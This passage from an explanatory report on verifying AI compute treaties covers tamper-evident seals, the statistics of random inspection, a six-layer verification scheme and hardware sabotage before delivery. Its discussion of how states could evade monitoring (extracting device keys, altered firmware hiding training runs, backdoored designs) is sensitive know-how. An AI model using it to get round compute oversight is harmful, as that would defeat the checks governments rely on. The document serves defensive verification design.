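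These tests are 20 to 30 years old, so they do not show how long a seal made today would withstand attack. The better hardware in earlier sections already works on the anti-evidence principle. IBM's security module erases its keys when opened, and a PUF wall can no longer recreate its key after someone drills through it. If a sealed accelerator can still sign with its device key, the signature is evidence that nobody has opened it. A cheating state then has to extract the key instead of repairing a seal. Extracting a key takes much more skill than most of Johnston's attacks, but states have laboratories for such work.

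### How many devices inspectors need to check

Suppose a state has tampered with a share *f* of its accelerators, and an inspection recognises tampering with probability *d*. Inspectors choose *n* devices at random. Each inspection has a probability of *f·d* of exposing the state, so the probability that at least one does so is

*P = 1 − (1 − f·d)ⁿ*

If the state has tampered with 1 per cent of its devices and inspectors always recognise tampering, 300 inspections give

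*P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent*

The table applies the formula to a state with 100,000 GPUs and 300 inspections, where *P* is the chance that inspectors detect at least one tampered device. If inspectors recognise tampering only half the time, *P* falls to 78 per cent. If they always recognise it but the state has tampered with only 0.1 per cent of its devices, *P* is 26 per cent.

| GPUs with tampering | Example of what the state could do | *P* if *d* = 1 | *P* if *d* = 0.5 |
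|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy a protected model | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| 100 | Fine-tune or run a model against the rules | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | Train a new model in secret | 95% | 78% |
| 10,000 | Train a much larger one | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Random inspection therefore works well against cheating that needs thousands of devices. If the state altered 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would have a 78 per cent chance of catching it even if they recognised only one case of tampering in 20. But if it altered only one GPU, they would have to inspect 95,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

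The formula also assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to detect tampering. This is reasonable if *d* is 0.5 because inspectors are sometimes careless. But *d* might be 0.5 because there is an even chance that the state has a method the inspectors don't know about. In that case they will miss either every tampered device or none, and *P* cannot rise above 50 per cent however many devices they check. Johnston's attacks were of this kind, since the normal procedure would have found nothing. To guard against an unknown method, inspectors would have to take some accelerators to a laboratory and dismantle them.

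Accidental damage to seals makes inspection results harder to interpret. If handling damages one seal in 1,000 and the state has tampered with one device in 1,000, a sample of 300 will contain, on average, 0.3 accidentally damaged seals and 0.3 altered devices. A single damaged seal would then be about as likely to result from an accident as from cheating. For unclear findings like this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary pause at the data centre only if doubts remain.

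### Six layers of verification

Since a state may have a method that no inspector can recognise, a treaty shouldn't depend on one kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it could reveal cheating | Main weakness |
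|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The accelerator signs a record of its work | The owner or maker may have compromised the chip |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips or servers | The most revealing positions require redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements don't match the declared work | Small amounts of hidden work fall within the margin of error |
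| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports a violation | The state may choose loyal staff |
| Interviews | Employees contradict each other or the records | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal a violation | Other countries may be unable to confirm the claim |

The chip layer depends on secure boot, because altered firmware could simply leave a training run out of the record. Baker and colleagues require secure boot to meet several conditions:

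- Anyone who tampers with it, physically or through software, must leave evidence. Switching it off counts as tampering.
- Unless the chip is tamper-proof, inspectors must check randomly chosen devices for that evidence.
- The chip must hold a signing key that the owner cannot read or replace without leaving evidence.
- The approved firmware must run all the time, not just when the verifier asks for a report. One way to check this is a counter inside the chip that goes up whenever it runs anything else.

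The maker normally decides which firmware the chip accepts. If the verifier doesn't trust the maker, it would need to take over that decision.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current accelerators are secure enough, partly because chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed before security. Replacing four million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The other layers are meant to work even if secure boot fails. Suppose a state has 10,000 GPUs that use 700 watts each, or 7 megawatts in total. It declares 2,000 of them idle but uses them to train a model, and it alters their firmware to hide the work. Power sensors would show up to 1.4 megawatts more than the declared work needs. If the verifier could estimate the expected power to within 0.7 megawatts, it would notice the difference, but it could miss a secret job on 1,000 GPUs.

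The state could also claim that its declared work had been unusually slow and had needed the extra power. To test this, the verifier would repeat randomly chosen parts of that work on computers it trusted. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping these computers in a room within a room. The verifier would supply and protect the computers, while the state would guard the outer room and keep its secrets from leaving.

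Network taps would provide separate evidence of what the GPUs were doing. A tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample of the data.

The layers that rely on people need no new hardware. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing a secret project, the chance of at least one doing so would be 95 per cent, by the same formula as for inspections. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A state can lower the chance further by choosing people it trusts and threatening them. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the protection from possible whistleblowers is probably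 getting weaker.

The three technical layers share a weakness, although Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. The taps and sensors would be in the state's own buildings, so they would need seals or tamper-evident enclosures just as the chips do. If each technical layer has a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation and the layers are independent, all three miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the state can defeat the seals on all three without leaving a trace, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 22 per cent. Using different kinds of seal from different makers would reduce this problem. The human layers add more protection than a fourth device in the same building would, because a state that defeats the sensors still has to employ people to do it.

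Baker and colleagues designed the scheme to oversee work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it also would not reliably detect that a state had opened one accelerator to copy a model.

### Sabotage before delivery

A state that helps design or make the hardware could build in a secret way to falsify reports or harm other countries' accelerators, so it may not need to tamper with the hardware later. Petrie and Aarne mention faults that a signal or timer could trigger, and subtle errors that would slow down a rival's research. They compare these errors to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

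If the sabotage happens during manufacture, sampling can help. Aarne and Petrie suggest exhaustive tests on about one finished device in 1,000, including detailed images of the chip and an attempt to trigger its tamper response. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent*

The chance that testing would catch at least one altered device would be about 10 per cent if 100 had been altered and more than 99 per cent if 5,000 had. The factory would also send chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and each customer would receive a random mixture of devices, so a state that had sabotaged one batch couldn't arrange to buy it. Aarne and Petrie would put inspectors from rival countries in the factories and pay outsiders to look for weaknesses in the whole process.

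A flaw in the design is harder to detect, even though every device contains it. Inspectors could confirm that a chip matches its design by removing its layers one at a time and scanning them with an electron microscope, but they would also have to check the design itself for back doors. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states design the hardware together and justify every choice, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. They consider this most important for the enclosure, because the science of physical protection is less developed than cryptography, and mathematical proof is less useful there.

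Rival blocs that cannot work together could duplicate parts instead. Everything would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their results differed. A false report would require both blocs to collude. But either bloc could disable the other's accelerators by programming its processor to disagree at a chosen moment. A vote among three processors, described in the previous section, avoids this because the other two can outvote a sabotaged one. Aarne and Petrie think duplication might raise the cost of security from, for example, 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

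They also propose that each bloc make the enclosures for the other's accelerators, since each would want to make an enclosure that the other could not open. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor because a hidden flaw in its licensing system could let the maker restrict its rival's chips. An enclosure that destroys its contents raises the same concern, because the maker could add a timer to trigger the destruction. The arrangement is safer for enclosures that only record tampering.

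### When evidence comes too late

Ansari's standard for states is that an attack should leave evidence for inspectors to find later. This is sensible for a limit on large training runs, because a secret run needs many devices for months, and a state acting covertly has something to lose if other governments find out.

Inspectors also have to find tampering early enough for other governments to respond. Suppose a secret run lasts three months and uses 1 per cent of a state's accelerators. If inspectors check 100 random devices a month and always recognise tampering, they have a 63 per cent chance of detecting the run within one month, 87 per cent within two and 95 per cent within three. Other governments would probably have time to respond before the model was finished. With annual inspections, the run could end long before the next inspection.

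Ansari's standard is much less useful for an agreement meant to restrain a state after it stops cooperating. Petrie and colleagues want hardware to enforce rules because threats of punishment do not deter everyone. Terrorists may not care about punishment, and a powerful state may be able to resist it.

Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect but useful verification. They say its short-notice inspections made secret violations harder. The example is discouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

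Evidence of tampering also comes too late when a state needs to open only one device. Suppose one country lets another run its AI model on sealed accelerators. If the second country opens one and copies the model, an inspector who finds the damage a month later cannot get the model back. The accelerator has to erase its keys before the attacker reaches them, though in this case it does not have to destroy the chip as well. But Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, so a government that could not accept losing a model should not let it leave the country.
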